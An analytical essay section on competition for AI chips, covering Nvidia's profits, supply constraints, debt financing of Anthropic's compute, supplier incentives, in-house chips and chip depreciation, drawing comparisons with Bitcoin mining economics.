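Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips that cloud companies buy, has profited greatly from the shortage. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). Nvidia therefore kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, compared with 41 cents for Bitmain in 2016, the best year in Bitmain's draft prospectus. Nvidia's quarterly profit was almost four times Anthropic's third-quarter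 revenue.

Some of Nvidia's suppliers can raise their own prices. Memory accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Dylan Patel says memory makers have been raising prices quickly, while TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, has raised them slowly. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

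A developer's success in bidding for chips also depends on TSMC's capacity to make them. SemiAnalysis calls the foundry a "kingmaker" among companies that want its 3-nanometre production lines. In 2026, TSMC has been giving AI customers priority over makers of consumer electronics, which increases the total supply of AI chips but doesn't favour any one developer.

In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the shortage can last. He estimates that $6 billion invested in chip factories can produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year. At $50 million per megawatt, each gigawatt could earn a developer $50 billion a year, so everyone involved has a strong reason to expand.

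Dylan Patel agrees about the incentive but thinks the response will take years, because the demand has to reach companies far up the supply chain. For example, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in the machines that print advanced chips, only recently accepted that it needs to make enough for about 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Yearly additions would grow by two-thirds in 2027 but by only about a third in 2029. A developer that kept tripling its compute would soon need nearly all of the new supply. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken most of the compute that others now hold, global spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute.

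### Who can compete for the chips

Far fewer newcomers can dilute the leader's share in frontier AI than in Bitcoin mining, because it is much harder to get started. A new miner can begin with a single machine. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A new frontier developer also has to find sites with large power connections and recruit researchers, to whom Meta offered enormous pay packages in 2025.

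Some developers compete with much less computing capacity. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, yet their models aren't far behind. Based on Epoch AI's cost figure, that much capacity would cost $4 billion to $8 billion to build.

The leader also has to outbid companies that don't develop frontier models, including those that sell access to open-weight models. Dylan Patel says it isn't hard to make money this way at the usual price of compute. These companies buy or rent chips that the leader might want, even though they don't threaten its research.

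Companies with large income from other businesses could grow fastest. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to have built about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Dylan Patel considers SpaceX and Meta the only plausible candidates for third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

But such a company may earn more by renting out its compute than by using it. SpaceX has agreed to rent compute to Anthropic, a more successful competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gives Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another data centre.

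### Who pays for the chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project. Even with no other costs, Anthropic would have needed more than five years to pay that much from revenue at the November rate.

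Investors committed $34.5 billion of this debt to buy TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. They lend the money in stages to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans with interest. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

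Investors charge 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The second rate is higher partly because the unsupported debt is repaid last. Even so, some investors were willing to rely directly on Anthropic and the value of the chips for repayment.

Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, stops paying. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which became known for mining bitcoin, are developing three of the sites.

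Larger developers get such support too. The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long* mentions $100 billion of credit support from Nvidia for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Broadcom and two large investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. If lenders offer the leading developers similar terms, borrowing will help all of them buy chips faster without changing their shares of the total much.

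The five largest cloud companies were on course to be investing more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, so they also need to borrow. Dylan Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure through 2029, with about $5 trillion of it funded by debt. If lenders and other investors became more cautious, developers with high revenue or a rich parent company could keep buying chips while others had to stop.

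### Whether suppliers would favour one developer

In Arnosti and Weinberg's model of mining, the best chip maker sells to its competitors because they would otherwise buy from the next-best maker. Nvidia has a simpler reason to sell widely, since it earns nearly all its income from hardware. A single developer that bought most of its chips could demand lower prices or threaten to switch suppliers.

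Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies finance their purchases. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Dylan Patel interprets this as an attempt by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "engineer a multipolar world" of customers.

Nvidia could still favour some customers over others. During a shortage, it can sell every chip it makes no matter which customers it chooses, and the next-best maker has few chips to spare for the customers Nvidia turns away. Nvidia's support for OpenAI's data centre shows that it will back one very large customer, but not that it would sell that customer most of its chips.

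Google resembles the company in the model that both makes chips and mines. About three-quarters of its compute comes from its own TPUs. It uses some of its compute for DeepMind and says it devotes about half to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter. That is more compute than DeepMind used in total at the end of 2025, so Google could greatly increase DeepMind's share by selling less compute.

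According to the model, Google would achieve little by refusing to sell chips to Anthropic if Anthropic could get similar ones from Nvidia or Amazon. Google would lose the income and still face the same competitor. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it benefits when Anthropic grows. But a refusal would hold Anthropic back if other suppliers had no chips to spare.

Google has evidently been short of compute itself, since it rented some from SpaceX at a very high price. It may have kept selling TPUs because it had already promised them to customers, or because Anthropic could earn more from them than DeepMind could and so would pay more for them. If DeepMind's models came to earn as much per chip as Anthropic's, Google would have less reason to sell, and Anthropic might lose a major supplier. Even then, Google would not have most of the world's compute, since it owned only a quarter of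 the total at the end of 2025.

### Long contracts and in-house chips

Capponi and colleagues found that new hardware tends to even out miners' shares unless large miners have a significant advantage in acquiring it. An AI developer can get this advantage by ordering early. Renting a gigawatt at $13 million per megawatt costs $13 billion a year. A developer that has to rent one at short notice for $40 million per megawatt pays $27 billion a year more.

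Anthropic used to be cautious about such commitments. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had limited its orders for fear that the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Patel thought this had left Anthropic badly placed compared with OpenAI. Anthropic has since ordered far more, as the title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates. OpenAI's early orders gave it an advantage but did not stop Anthropic from catching up. Either company's contracts could become a burden, because it would have to keep paying even if its revenue fell.

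A developer could also lower its costs by designing its own chips, as OpenAI is doing. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to supply. Servers account for about 60% of the cost of a large AI data centre. If a developer's own chips halved the price of its servers, the total cost would fall by 30%, and the same money would buy 43% more compute. In a year when its rivals doubled their compute, the developer could increase its own by 143% by reinvesting the same fraction of its revenue.

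In-house chips would give an AI developer a large advantage if the advantage lasted, but they need the same scarce memory and foundry capacity as other chips. Rivals can also design their own chips or buy them from a company that already has. Anthropic is buying TPUs from Google to install in data centres that it rents through Fluidstack, which gives it an alternative to Nvidia without designing its own chips.

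### How long AI chips keep earning

Rosenthal's comparison in *Depreciation* suggests that AI chips might lose their value as quickly as mining machines, whose economic life de Vries and Stoll put at about 16 months. A leading developer would then have to replace most of its chips every year or two to keep its share.

AI chips seem to last longer than Bitcoin miners, mainly because they cost little to run compared with what they earn. At the hashprice of December 6, 2026, electricity took about 85% of the revenue from Bitmain's S21 XP mining machine. Epoch AI puts the running costs of an AI data centre at about $0.9 million per megawatt a year, while the compute rents for $10 million to $15 million.

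Dylan Patel says the newest AI chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Even if a megawatt of old chips earned only a fifth as much as a megawatt of new ones, the old chips would bring in $2 million to $3 million, more than twice their running costs. An owner with a limited power supply might still replace them, since new chips would earn far more from the same power. But the old chips are worth keeping while chips are scarcer than power.

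Prices in 2026 support this. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and Patel argued in the March interview that it was worth more than it had been three years earlier. A builder who spends $38 million per megawatt and rents it out for $13 million a year needs just over three years to recover the money, and would have recovered only about 40% after 16 months. The investors who financed Anthropic's TPUs accepted a five-year lease, so they evidently expect the chips to stay useful for longer than that, though Broadcom's support protects most of them if they are wrong.

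Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that research papers are citing older chips less often. Citations of Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, are down 34%. However, researchers' choice of chips is a poor guide to what data centres earn, and the V100 still appears in papers after nine years, which is longer than most mining machines stay in use.

The strongest evidence that chips have long useful lives comes from a shortage, when owners can rent out almost any working chip. If supply catches up with demand, rents will fall, most of all for older chips. Chips' lifespan has little effect on developers' shares for now, because if the world's compute triples every year, chips more than two years old provide at most a ninth of it. Lifespan matters more to the lenders, who may have to sell the chips if a developer can't repay them.

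Lenders can at least expect to find a buyer for AI chips, which, unlike mining ASICs, have many uses. A struggling AI developer can rent its chips to a competitor, or to a company that uses them for advertising or drug research. That makes it easier for a successful developer to take over its rivals' compute, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. If Anthropic's models fell behind, the cloud companies could rent its compute to someone else as Anthropic's leases ran out.
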